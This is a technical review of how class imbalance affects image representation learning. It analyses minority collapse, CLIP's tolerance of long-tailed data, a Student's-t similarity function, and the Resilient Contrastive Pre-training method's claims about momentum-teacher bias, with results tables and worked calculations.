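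Another of their experiments separates the effect of crowding from that of scarcity. The researchers kept five or six images in each rare class and compared a training set in which the frequent classes were equally small with one in which they were 1,000 times larger. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse with the larger set, in some cases below 10%, because the network assigned many rare-class images to frequent classes. In a growing archive, accuracy on a class can therefore fall simply because other classes have gained images.

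An obvious way to correct the imbalance is to repeat the rare images. In the simplified model, repeating each one ten times has the same effect on the solution as having ten times as many. Real networks benefit less reliably. On FashionMNIST with R = 1,000 and five frequent classes, repetition raised a VGG-11's accuracy on the rare classes from 20% to 57%. For a ResNet-18 with seven frequent classes, it raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Repeating each rare image 1,000 times, which balances the classes exactly, never gave the best test accuracy, as expected, since copies of six photographs add no new information about a class. Repetition also requires labels, which most pre-training data lack.

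### Damage to the classifier or to the encoder?

Minority collapse happens in the class vectors, which developers discard when they reuse an encoder for another task, but it can also affect the encoder. Once two rare classes share a vector, an image has the same loss under either label, so training no longer pushes the two classes' embeddings apart. The embeddings may still differ, because shapes and textures learned from frequent classes can also distinguish rare ones.

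One comparison suggests that much of the damage from class imbalance is in the classifier. *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (Liu, HaoChen and colleagues, 2021) reports 49.3% accuracy for a network trained with labels on ImageNet-LT. Retraining only the network's classifier, with rare classes sampled more often, raised accuracy to 52.0%.

The other comparison, which uses CLIP, shows a much larger contrast. Yang and colleagues reproduce results for the ImageNet-LT classes with fewer than 20 training images, on which a linear probe trained on ImageNet-LT scored 19.0% and CLIP's zero-shot classifier scored 69.6%. Neither method changes the encoder, and the zero-shot classifier is also linear, because it compares an image's embedding with those of the class names. The embeddings therefore contained enough information to recognise the rare classes, but training a probe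 on unbalanced labels did not recover it. A low probe score on rare classes is evidence against an encoder only if the probe had enough labelled examples of them.

### How the angles change from ImageNet to ImageNet-LT

Yang and colleagues pre-trained an image-text model on ImageNet and again on ImageNet-LT to examine the embeddings. For each class in the test set, they averaged the image embeddings into an image centre and the text embeddings into a text centre. They then measured three angles.

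The within-class angle is the angle between a class's image centre and its text centre, and should be small. The paper calls it "intra-class compactness", but it measures how well a class's pictures and captions agree, not how widely its pictures scatter. The between-class angle is the average angle from a class's image centre to the text centres of the other classes, and should be large. The out-of-distribution (OOD) angle compares the known classes with 100 image and text centres the researchers obtained from OOD samples, and should also be large.

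| Training data | Similarity used in training | Within-class angle | Between-class angle | OOD angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cosine | 33.0° | 84.3° | 98.4° |
| ImageNet-LT | Cosine | 49.2° | 76.5° | 80.7° |
| ImageNet-LT | T-distributed | 36.2° | 85.6° | 101.3° |

With cosine similarity, all three angles got worse on ImageNet-LT. The text centre of a wrong class was on average 51 degrees further from an image centre than that of the correct class on ImageNet, but only 27 degrees further on ImageNet-LT. Unfamiliar inputs also became harder to detect. The OOD angle exceeded the between-class angle by 14 degrees on ImageNet but by only 4 on ImageNet-LT, so an unknown kind of object was hardly further from a known class than another known class was. This would leave little room for a distance threshold to separate unknown objects from known ones.

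An average over all other classes can hide confusion between a few similar ones. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs separated the classes they did badly on poorly from most others. Models trained on 400 million or more pairs confused such classes only with a few near neighbours. The between-class angle is informative for a small model like the one in the table, but it could suggest good separation in a large model that still cannot tell two species of heron apart.

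### Imbalance or a smaller dataset?

Yang and colleagues attribute the worse angles to imbalance, but ImageNet-LT is also much smaller than ImageNet, with about 116,000 training images compared with 1.28 million, so either difference could be responsible. The within-class angle also grew for the frequent classes, which fits a general shortage of data better than it fits crowding, since crowding should leave frequent classes with more room. If both runs had the same number of training steps, each ImageNet-LT image appeared about eleven times as often, which makes memorisation more likely.

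ImageNet-LT is a fixed dataset, so the experiment also doesn't cover a class that was common early in training and became rare later. The encoder might have learned to recognise such a class before it became rare.

A fair test of imbalance compares the long-tailed set with a balanced set of the same size, which has about 116 images per class. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for two other training methods, MoCo v2 (a contrastive method that uses no labels) and ordinary supervised training. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on balanced and long-tailed samples of ImageNet at several sizes, then trained a linear probe on the full, balanced ImageNet training set. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

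| Pre-training images | MoCo v2, balanced | MoCo v2, long-tailed | Supervised, balanced | Supervised, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 54.3 | 52.9 |
| 87,000 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 51.6 | 49.6 |
| 58,000 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 46.1 | 44.0 |
| 29,000 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 40.5 | 37.3 |
| 14,000 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 24.9 |

At a fixed dataset size, imbalance lowered performance by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points for MoCo v2 and by 1.4 to 3.2 for supervised training. Dataset size had a much larger effect. Cutting the balanced set from 116,000 images to 14,000 lowered performance by about 20 points for MoCo v2 and 28 for supervised training. The smallest differences could be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for these figures.

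The pattern was similar when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on four other collections (birds, cars, aircraft and pets). At 116,000 images, MoCo v2 averaged 80.3% after balanced pre-training and 80.2% after long-tailed pre-training. The supervised encoder averaged 76.6% and 75.5%.

These results come from different models and a different measure, so they don't prove that dataset size caused the change in angles, but they show that a similar reduction in size can do great harm without any imbalance. The increase from 33 to 49 degrees therefore can't be used to estimate how imbalance affects a representation. The probe also had unusually many labels, since it was trained on the whole ImageNet training set, even for classes that had only five images in pre-training. Performance could be much worse in an application where a class is rare both in pre-training and among the new labels.

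Severe imbalance does have its own effect. Wen and colleagues trained CLIP on several samples of web data, each with about 450,000 image-text pairs. Accuracy on a class depended more strongly on the class's frequency for models trained on samples that kept the web's extreme imbalance than for one trained on a less imbalanced sample.

### A similarity function with a sharp peak

To counter the crowding, Yang and colleagues replace cosine similarity with a function modelled on Student's t-distribution. If c is the cosine of the angle between an embedding and a class centre, the similarity is

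T(c) = 2 / (κ(1 − c) + 1)

The concentration κ sets how sharply the similarity peaks. With κ = 16, the similarity is 2 when the two vectors coincide, 0.77 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.12 at a cosine of 0. This is meant to give an image of a frequent class little influence on a rare class's centre unless the image lies very close to that centre.

The paper calls this function light-tailed compared with the von Mises-Fisher similarity, exp(κc), a standard choice for unit vectors. InfoNCE uses the same exponential, with κ = 1/τ. However, the paper's plot compares the new function at κ = 16 or more with the von Mises-Fisher function at κ = 1. When both use κ = 16, the new function has the heavier tail. At a cosine of 0.5, it is at 11% of its peak value, compared with 0.03% for the von Mises-Fisher function.

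The paper also claims that, for any κ of at least 1, an embedding from a frequent class has a smaller gradient on a rare class's centre under the new function. Differentiating the two functions with respect to the centre gives the embedding multiplied by

2κ / (κ(1 − c) + 1)² for T, and κ exp(κc) for von Mises-Fisher

At κ = 16 and a cosine of 0, these coefficients are 0.11 and 16, so the claim holds by a wide margin. At a cosine of −0.5, they are about 0.051 and 0.005, so the claim fails. The coefficients are equal at a cosine of about −0.35, an angle of 110 degrees. The average angles in the table above are all smaller, so the exception probably matters little in practice.

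How the similarity enters the training loss also matters. If T replaces the exponential in InfoNCE, the relevant gradients are those of the logarithms, with coefficients κ/(κ(1 − c) + 1) for T and κ for the exponential, so the coefficient for T is never larger. The design can therefore reduce the influence of distant embeddings, even though the claim about the original functions is too strong.

On ImageNet-LT, the new similarity function reduced the within-class angle to 36.2 degrees and raised the other two angles above their ImageNet values. These results do not show that the function removed a bias caused by imbalance. A function that is high only near a cosine of 1 might also draw matching images and captions closer on balanced data, and the comparison did not include a run with the new function on ImageNet.

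Accuracy is a better test. The researchers used the new similarity in pre-training, fine-tuning, both, or neither, and measured accuracy on ImageNet-LT.

| Stage that uses the T-distributed similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 56.0% |
| Pre-training only | 58.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 65.1% |
| Both | 69.4% |

Using the similarity function in pre-training added 2.7 or 4.3 points, depending on whether fine-tuning also used it, while using it in fine-tuning added 9.1 or 10.7, depending on pre-training. The image encoder stays frozen during the paper's fine-tuning, so the larger gain comes from the layers on top rather than from better image embeddings. In those layers, the function also determines which of several small networks processes each input. The paper attributes the larger gain to the classifier's explicit class centres, which the function can act on directly, whereas pre-training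 contains the classes only implicitly.

The result is sensitive to κ. Accuracy was 67.2% at κ = 4, 69.4% at 16, 64.9% at 64 and 61.1% at 128. When the researchers let training adjust κ, it settled at 16.37, almost the same as the best fixed value, but accuracy was 1.1 points lower, at 68.3%. The paper attributes the difference to the extra parameter. It could also be variation between runs, in which case a gain of 2.7 points from pre-training is not much larger than the noise.

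The full method outperformed LiVT, the strongest earlier method that the paper lists as trained from scratch. With images of 384 by 384 pixels, its overall accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 63.8% for LiVT. On classes with fewer than 20 images, its accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 42.7% for LiVT. At the standard, lower resolution, the full method's overall accuracy was 67.6%.

But the new method also learned from captions. Yang and colleagues built OpenMMlo, a collection of about 740,000 image-caption pairs, by adding captions to ImageNet-LT, Places-LT (scenes) and iNaturalist 2018 (species). InstructBLIP, an existing image-text model, generated the captions, and the researchers masked words that name the class. The remaining text can still reveal the class. One caption for a red panda mentions bamboo shoots and the mountains of southern China. InstructBLIP must have learned such facts from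 its own training data, so even a class with only a few pictures in OpenMMlo can have informative descriptions. Part of the advantage on rare classes may come from these captions rather than from the similarity function.

To test the detection of unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. This share was lower than CIDER's, an earlier method, on three of four test collections, including photographs of house numbers (8.3% against 12.6%). It was higher on pictures of textures (45.1% against 35.6%). The method also takes training targets from a momentum teacher, and *Resilient Contrastive Pre-training* examines how that teacher itself affects rare classes.

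### Why training without labels tolerates imbalance

Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of label-free training to what an encoder learns from the frequent classes. An encoder trained with labels needs only the features that tell those classes apart, while one trained without labels has to capture whatever makes one image differ from another. Some of those features also identify rare classes.

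They prove this for a simplified case with linear networks and three classes. The two frequent classes differ along one direction in the data, but their examples also vary strongly along a second direction. The rare class differs from both along that second direction. Supervised training learns the first direction, plus another that fits the few rare examples by chance. The label-free method learns the first and second directions because the data vary most along them.

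An experiment with altered CIFAR-10 images tested the same idea. Five frequent classes had 5,000 images each. Their left halves showed an object of the labelled class, and their right halves came from random images. Five rare classes had ten images each, with the left half blank and an object of the labelled class on the right. A network trained with labels could therefore classify the frequent images from the left half alone.

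After pre-training, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 25,000 images of the rare classes. It reached 70.1% accuracy with embeddings from SimCLR, a contrastive method, and 44.3% with embeddings from supervised training. Supervised pre-training on the 50 rare images alone gave 36.5%, about the same as a network with random weights. So nearly everything useful that SimCLR's encoder learned about the rare classes came from images of the frequent ones.

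The researchers designed this experiment so that the frequent images contained the features that the rare classes needed. Many real cases are similar, since a rare bird has feathers and a beak like common ones. But recognizing a rare medical image may depend on a pattern that appears nowhere else in the data, and then no amount of data from frequent classes will help.

Models trained without labels can also overfit rare classes. On an unbalanced CIFAR-10, the gap between training loss and validation loss was 0.081 for rare classes and 0.035 for frequent ones. Liu and colleagues therefore regularised rare images more strongly. They had no labels to identify these images, so they treated images in sparse regions of the feature space as rare. Probe accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.6%, close to the 85.8% that the unmodified method achieved on a balanced set of the same size.

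### How far does CLIP's tolerance go?

Wen and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on the class's frequency than a supervised classifier's does. One reason is that CLIP compares each image only with the captions in the current batch, whereas a supervised ImageNet classifier compares it with all 1,000 classes at every step. In one of the study's datasets, a batch of 1,024 captions covers about 600 classes.

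To test this explanation, they trained a supervised classifier that compared each image with a random subset of the classes. Its predictions became much less biased towards frequent classes and about as robust as those of a CLIP model trained on simple captions made from class names. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best. The researchers suggest that when an image belongs to a rare class, most of the frequent classes are absent from the comparison and can't dominate it. More descriptive captions and more training data also made CLIP more robust.

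When training compares only the items in a batch, the model seldom has to distinguish between two rare classes, because they seldom appear in the same batch. In a batch of 256 images drawn at random from ImageNet-LT, two particular classes with five images each appear together about once in 8,000 batches, or once in 18 passes through the data. Some contrastive methods reduce this problem by storing embeddings from earlier batches as extra negatives.

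CLIP's tolerance of rare classes also depends on scale. Wen and colleagues took a set of about 450,000 images and cut some classes to one image or none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this set failed on those classes. It did much better with a frozen text encoder from an existing CLIP model, which had learned about the missing classes from web captions. A supervised classifier matched it only when it used both class vectors from that text encoder and random subsets of classes during training. When the classifier learned its own class vectors, the vectors for classes without images collapsed together, much as in minority collapse.

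In CLIP models trained on web-scale data, class frequency was only weakly related to most measures of how the image embeddings were arranged. The pattern was clearer in the text embeddings, where frequent classes were packed more densely and rare ones lay further apart, the opposite of what happens in a supervised classifier. These models still do much better on some classes than on others. The researchers suspect that this is partly because some ImageNet labels are ambiguous, such as the separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and more data will not resolve that ambiguity.

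Models trained without labels can also be sensitive to class imbalance. DINO, a self-supervised method, compares each image with 65,536 learned vectors called prototypes, which work much like class vectors. When Wen and colleagues pre-trained DINO on LAIONet, a highly unbalanced set of web images, it did notably worse on 11 of 12 other datasets than DINO pre-trained on ImageNet. The two sets contain different pictures, so imbalance may not be the only cause. However, using a random quarter of the prototypes at each training step recovered most of the lost performance without changing the data, which suggests that competition among the prototypes was a large part of the problem.

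## Does a slowly updated teacher network preserve the bias of older data?

A momentum teacher trails the network it averages, typically by 100 to 1,000 training steps, so its targets still reflect the older data for a while after the data change. Yang, Lu and Yu (2025), in *Rolling with the Punches*, argue that this delay builds up a bias in the representation, and they propose Resilient Contrastive Pre-training (RCP) to correct it. RCP improves accuracy, but its main experiments use datasets that never change, so the improvement there cannot come from removing the bias of older data.

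### How far behind is the teacher?

Gradient descent changes the weights of the trained network, the student, at every step. The teacher receives no gradients. If gₜ is a weight in the student at step t and mₜ the same weight in the teacher, the update is

mₜ = λ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) gₜ₋₁

The momentum λ is a number just below 1. Substituting the formula into itself shows what the teacher consists of:

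mₜ = (1 − λ) [gₜ₋₁ + λ gₜ₋₂ + λ² gₜ₋₃ + …]

Each update multiplies the influence of earlier student weights on the teacher by λ, so their influence halves after ln 0.5 / ln λ steps, or about 693 steps for λ = 0.999.

The lag follows from the same update. Suppose a student weight grows by a constant amount v per step. Once the gap between the two networks is constant, the teacher weight also grows by v per step. Each update moves the teacher by (1 − λ) times the gap, so the gap must be v/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.999 the gap is 1,000v, which means the teacher is 1,000 steps behind the student.

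| Momentum | Influence halves after | Lag behind a steadily moving student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 100 steps |
| 0.996 | 173 steps | 250 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 1,000 steps |

How much time the teacher's lag represents depends on the stream. Suppose a team trains once, in order, on the 12.7 billion dated image-caption pairs of TiC-CLIP, in batches of 4,096. The pairs span about nine years, so if they are spread evenly, one day's data takes roughly 940 steps, and a teacher 1,000 steps behind is about a day out of date. A hospital that collects 100,000 scans a year and trains on each one once, in batches of 256, takes only 390 steps a year, so the same teacher would be about two and a half years out of date. Slow drift on the web is therefore unlikely to leave a teacher far out of date, but a small stream or an abrupt change could.

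Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim than delay. They say that outdated information in the teacher can lead to a "progressively amplified" mismatch with current data, because the student learns from the teacher and the teacher then averages the student. A toy model shows what this feedback can do. Describe each network by a single number, and let the current data call for the value x. The student quickly settles at a compromise, αm + (1 − α)x, where α is the teacher's share of the pull. Each update then multiplies the gap between the teacher and x by

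1 − (1 − λ)(1 − α)

With λ = 0.999 and α = 0.5, the gap halves every 1,386 steps instead of every 693. With α = 0.9, halving takes about 6,900 steps. Feedback can greatly prolong the old bias, but the gap still shrinks as long as the new data have some influence on the student. Real networks are less orderly, and an early bias might lead training to a solution it never leaves, although the averaging formula alone does not produce this effect.

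### The causal argument

Yang and colleagues support their claim with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables are the drift D, the features X of an input, the bias B in the teacher, and the prediction Y. Drift affects which features appear (D → X). Features and drift affect the teacher's bias (X → B and D → B), and features and bias determine the prediction (X → Y and B → Y).

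Drift is a confounder in this graph, a common cause that makes two things correlate even where neither causes the other. It connects X to Y through the path X ← D → B → Y. For example, if certain background scenery and herons were both frequent in the same period, a model could associate the two because of the period rather than because of anything in the picture.

The standard correction is the backdoor adjustment. Divide the drift into separate contexts d₁, d₂ and so on, such as an early and a late period. Ordinary training estimates

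P(Y|X) = Σᵢ P(Y | X, B = h(X, dᵢ)) P(dᵢ|X)

where h(X, dᵢ) is the teacher's bias for that input in that context. The adjustment replaces the last factor:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σᵢ P(Y | X, B = h(X, dᵢ)) P(dᵢ)

The notation do(X) means that someone sets X from outside, which removes the arrow from D to X. Each context is then weighted by how common it is overall, regardless of the input.

A model might label a blurred picture a heron with probability 0.9 under the early period's bias and 0.5 under the late period's. If 80% of such pictures come from the early period, the ordinary estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the two periods are equally long, the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

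The adjustment has two problems even before it is implemented. First, the adjusted figure averages over both periods, while a model in use today needs the late-period figure of 0.5. The adjustment would give that figure only if P(dᵢ) put all its weight on the present, and the method would then need a way to identify the present context. Second, the adjustment does not block the path X → B → Y. Yang and colleagues describe B as a mediator that weakens the direct effect of X on Y, but do(X) measures the total effect, including any effect that passes through the teacher's bias.

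Computing the sum would require a separate prediction for every context at every step. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues average the bias first and then predict once:

P(Y|do(X)) ≈ P(Y | X, B = Σᵢ h(X, dᵢ) P(dᵢ))

This shortcut, the normalized weighted geometric mean, is common in image captioning. It is accurate when the contexts differ little. Suppose one context adds 0 to the score of a two-way classifier and the other adds 4. The two probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, but the shortcut gives 0.88, the probability at the average score of 2.

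### Where the method leaves the derivation

RCP builds on MoCo v3, which Chen, Xie and He (2021) developed for vision transformers (ViTs) in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. ViTs process an image as a sequence of small patches. The student turns one view of each image into a vector q, the query, and the teacher turns the other view into a vector k, the key. In the InfoNCE loss, each query's positive is the key from the same image, and its negatives are the other keys in the batch.

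RCP adds a module between the networks and the loss. The student also supplies v, its features before the small head that produces q, and the module computes

c = Softmax(q · k) · v

For a whole batch, q · k is a table of similarities between every query and every key. The softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one, so c is a weighted average of the student's features across the batch. InfoNCE then compares the averages for the two views instead of comparing q with k. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles self-attention, the central operation in a transformer, in structure. However, RCP mixes features between different images.

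The module's weights do not match the derivation. The backdoor adjustment replaces the input-dependent P(dᵢ|X) with P(dᵢ), but the module's softmax weights still depend on the input because they come from the similarity between the input's query and the keys. The module also contains no drift contexts or estimates of how common each one is, and instead averages over images in the same batch.

The keys come from the momentum teacher, the network whose bias the method is supposed to correct. If that bias places a rare bird's key among those of a common bird, the weights will mix in features of the common bird.

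The implementation also loses the order of time at this point. The equations refer to an "adaptation window" from step t to step t + τ, which the implementation represents with a large batch. A batch from a stream could cover a period of time, but images drawn at random from a shuffled archive have no temporal order. The derivation also passes both X and the averaged bias to the predictor, whereas the loss receives only the mixture c.

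The scale of q and k determines how strongly the module mixes images. If the similarities were plain cosines, with 1 for the matching image and 0 for 9,599 others, the matching image would get a weight of 0.03%, and c would be close to an average of the whole batch. If the similarities were 20 times larger, the matching image would get nearly all the weight, and the module would do almost nothing. The module may still be a good addition to contrastive training, but the causal derivation does not explain why it should work.

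### What RCP improves

The main tests use a ViT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pre-trained on either ImageNet-LT or iNaturalist 2018, a long-tailed collection of species photographs. The table compares the accuracy of RCP and MoCo v3, in percent. The last three rows show results for models pre-trained on ImageNet-LT and tested on images different from those in ImageNet-LT.

| Test | MoCo v3 | RCP |
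|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, fine-tuned | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-LT, linear probe | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018, linear probe | 24.9 | 37.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 12.3 | 15.5 |

The improvement is consistent and probably larger than chance variation. Chen and colleagues found that repeating a MoCo v3 run on ImageNet often changed accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, although runs on a smaller dataset may vary more. Other methods sometimes came closer to RCP than MoCo v3 did. On the linear probes, RCP led DINO v2 (30.8%) by 2.0 points on ImageNet-LT and DINO (34.0%) by 3.3 points on iNaturalist.

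Yang and colleagues also added the module to DINO, another method with a momentum teacher. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 43.3% to 45.9% on ImageNet-LT and from 65.5% to 66.1% on iNaturalist.

RCP detected unfamiliar images better than MoCo v3 did, but still poorly. Its AUROC averaged 79.2% over four test collections, compared with 76.9% for DINO and 74.1% for MoCo v3. It mistook 71.7% of the unfamiliar images for familiar ones, while MoCo v3 mistook 76.9%. DINO did better than RCP on ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet.

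RCP's gains on ImageNet-LT look more like a general improvement in the features than the removal of a bias towards frequent classes, which should help rare classes most. In the linear probe, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on classes with more than 100 training images, by 5.3 on the middle group and by 7.9 on classes with fewer than 20. After fine-tuning, the gains were 1.4, 2.4 and 1.7 points, in the same order. MoCo v3's probe score on the rarest group was 0.0%, but the probe was trained on unbalanced labels, and the CLIP comparison showed that this can hide information that the embeddings contain.

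The angles between class centres are also evidence against the bias explanation. After MoCo v3 was trained on ImageNet-LT, the average angle from a rare class's centre to the other centres was 88.2 degrees in the full feature space, almost the same as the 89.3 degrees for frequent classes. Yang and colleagues illustrate the damage with a t-SNE plot in which the rare classes occupy a small corner, but t-SNE flattens the feature space and does not preserve distances reliably. Images were more scattered around their own class centre in rare classes (57.8 degrees) than in frequent ones (29.1 degrees), and RCP reduced these figures to 55.8 and 28.5 degrees. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training mainly affects this scatter rather than the separation between classes.

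### How much of the gain comes from larger batches?

The November 2025 version of the paper tests different lengths of the adaptation window, which in practice means different batch sizes. RCP scored 28.5% on the ImageNet-LT linear probe with batches of 4,096 images, the default for MoCo v3, and reached 32.8% only with batches of 9,600. If the MoCo v3 baseline used its default batch size, RCP's total advantage of 5.7 points consists of 1.4 points at equal batch size and 4.3 that came with the larger batch.

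Larger batches could help with rare classes because two such classes then appear in the same batch more often. Two particular ImageNet-LT classes with five images each appear together in about one in 37 batches of 4,096 images, and in about one in eight batches of 9,600. Each pass through the data has fewer batches at the larger size, but the two classes still appear together nearly twice as often per pass. This would happen even without a momentum teacher or drift.

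MoCo v3 might not have gained as much from the same change in batch size. On full ImageNet, Chen and colleagues measured accuracies of 71.5% with batches of about 1,000, 72.6% with 2,000, 72.2% with 4,000 and 69.7% with 6,000. They traced the decline to unstable training, which caused sudden dips in accuracy. RCP's module may allow it to use batches that would make MoCo v3's training unstable. Running MoCo v3 with batches of 9,600 would show whether it gains as much.

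RCP also differs from MoCo v3 in using a masked contrastive strategy, which hides part of the input. Yang and colleagues added it to make large batches practical, but masking also makes the training task harder and might improve the features by itself. The comparison between the two methods therefore combines the effects of the module, the batch size and the masking.

Changing the batch size also changes the teacher. Busbridge, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023) worked out a correction in *How to Scale Your EMA* (EMA stands for exponential moving average, the formula behind the momentum update). If a batch becomes κ times as large, one step replaces roughly κ old steps, so the momentum should change from λ to λ^κ. When the batch size increases from 4,096 to 9,600, κ is 2.34, and a momentum of 0.999 should fall to about 0.9977. Their experiments confirmed that without this correction the averaged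 network follows a different path, even in a simple problem with one parameter.

If Yang and colleagues left the momentum unchanged, the larger batch made the teacher average over 2.34 times as many images. By their argument, this should make the teacher more outdated, but accuracy rose. Because so much else changed at the same time, the result is only weak evidence that a slow teacher is harmless, but it doesn't support the view that a slow teacher is harmful.

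### Was there any older data to remember?

ImageNet-LT is a fixed dataset, so its mix of classes never changed during training. At a batch size of 9,600, one pass through it takes about 12 steps, and RCP's 800 passes take roughly 9,700. At a momentum of 0.999, a student weight's influence on the teacher halves in 693 steps, or about 57 passes. The teacher is therefore an average of students that had all been trained on the same dataset many times.

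When the mix of classes stays the same throughout training, a slowly updated teacher cannot preserve the bias of an older mix. It can still be less skilled than the student, because it is built from earlier versions of the student that had learned less. Yang and colleagues say that the teacher gives poor guidance on rare classes after seeing mostly frequent ones, but the student saw the same images, so this bias would not come from older data. Towards the end of training, the learning rate falls almost to zero, so the student hardly changes and the teacher catches up with it.

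The momentum in these runs may also have been lower. The settings listed for RCP omit it, and the text cites 0.999 as MoCo v3's value. But 0.999 comes from earlier versions of MoCo. For vision transformers, Chen and colleagues used 0.99 by default and found it worked best. At 0.99, the influence of old weights would halve in about six passes.

None of RCP's experiments varies the momentum, so they cannot show whether a faster teacher would have produced less bias. Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that, at equal dataset size, imbalance harmed MoCo v2, which has a momentum teacher, less than it harmed supervised training, which has none. If the teacher were a major source of bias towards frequent classes, we would expect imbalance to harm MoCo v2 more.

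### Contrastive and masked pre-training on ImageNet-LT

Yang and colleagues also compare contrastive methods with masked autoencoding (MAE). MAE hides a large part of each image and trains a network to reconstruct the hidden part. It uses neither a momentum teacher nor comparisons between images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of same-sized networks after fine-tuning.

| Method | Momentum teacher | ImageNet-LT | Its rarest classes | iNaturalist 2018 |
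|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 54.5 | 19.4 | 69.4 |
| RCP | Yes | 50.3 | 16.0 | 67.5 |
| MoCo v3 | Yes | 48.5 | 14.3 | 65.6 |
| DeiT | No | 48.4 | 12.8 | 61.0 |
| DINO v2 | Yes | 45.4 | 11.7 | 61.6 |
| DINO | Yes | 43.3 | 11.3 | 65.5 |
| Plain ViT | No | 31.6 | 6.9 | 54.6 |
| BYOL | Yes | 15.9 | 0.9 | 24.0 |

The paper lists DeiT and the plain ViT under contrastive pre-training, but both train a vision transformer with labels, and Chen and colleagues list DeiT as having no pre-training. DeiT scores within 0.1 points of MoCo v3 on ImageNet-LT, so a network trained without a momentum teacher does about as badly on the long tail as one trained with it. On iNaturalist, MoCo v3 leads DeiT by 4.6 points, which suggests that pre-training with a teacher can also help on unbalanced data. The training recipes differ in many ways, so neither comparison isolates the teacher's effect.

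The most striking result is BYOL's score of 15.9%, half that of the plain ViT. BYOL trains a student to predict the teacher's embedding of another view of the same image and uses no negatives. Yang and colleagues conclude that without negatives, frequent classes overwhelm the model, but DINO does not use other images as negatives either, and it scored 43.3%. BYOL's low score may reflect a failed or poorly tuned run. Chen and colleagues got 73.9% from BYOL with a ViT-B on full ImageNet, not far below MoCo v3's 76.5%, and they also found that BYOL's training could become unstable.

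MAE leads MoCo v3 by 3.9 points on frequent classes, 7.5 on the middle group and 5.1 on the rarest. Yang and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning is more vulnerable to drift because it relies more on global information in the data. In a dataset without drift, a simpler explanation is that MAE learns from the content of each image separately, so it needs neither large batches nor a suitable mix of negatives. The linear-probe comparison doesn't include MAE, so its lead after fine-tuning doesn't show that its frozen embeddings are better.

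Training after pre-training makes a larger difference than the choice among the better encoders. LiVT, which combines masked pre-training with fine-tuning designed for rare classes, reached 60.9% accuracy on ImageNet-LT and 41.0% on the rarest classes. PaCo, a method for training with unbalanced labels, reached 60.0% with a ResNet-50 and no separate pre-training.

### A test on dated data that is hard to interpret

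One of RCP's additional experiments does use dated data, the TiC-DataComp collection from the TiC-CLIP project. It compares RCP with several ways of training CLIP as new data arrive. RCP scores 54.1% on ImageNet, 45.9% on shifted versions of ImageNet and 54.6% on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. The best of the methods that continue training scores 53.0%, 44.3% and 54.4%. The reference model, retrained from scratch on all the data, scores 53.6%, 44.0% and 53.9%.

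Yang and colleagues call these results zero-shot and say that their method used only images, while the others learned from image-text pairs. This is puzzling because zero-shot classification and retrieval on Flickr30k both need text embeddings, which an image encoder trained without text cannot supply. They would need either a text encoder aligned with their image encoder, which would bring in information from text, or a classifier trained on labels, which would not be zero-shot. The paper does not explain which they used, so the scores cannot be compared with CLIP's.

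Even with that resolved, the table would not show whether the teacher was outdated. ImageNet and Flickr30k are standard tests that do not separate data by date, and Garg and colleagues had already found that an encoder can do well on standard tests while falling behind on recent data. Their dated retrieval test would be more informative, especially with results for the periods just before and just after a change.

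### What happens when researchers vary the momentum

Slowly updated teachers are useful when the data do not change. Chen and colleagues found that MoCo v3's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.5% to 74.3% when they lowered the momentum from 0.99 to 0, which makes the teacher a copy of the current student.

Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pros and Cons of Momentum Encoder*, compared six methods with and without a momentum teacher on CIFAR-100, using a small ResNet. Without momentum, BYOL's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, while MoCo v2, DINO and a related method, ReSSL, failed to learn anything. SimCLR and SimSiam, which normally have no momentum teacher, improved by 1.5 and 2.3 points when the researchers added one.

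Part of the benefit of a slowly updated teacher has been attributed to stability. In one experiment, a layer of BYOL was made small enough to plot its weights directly. Without momentum, the weights jumped suddenly about a quarter of the way through training, and accuracy dropped at the same time. Neither happened with momentum. A slow average smooths out such jumps by retaining old weights, which also delays the teacher's response to a change in the data. Lowering the momentum to follow drift more closely would therefore sacrifice some stability.

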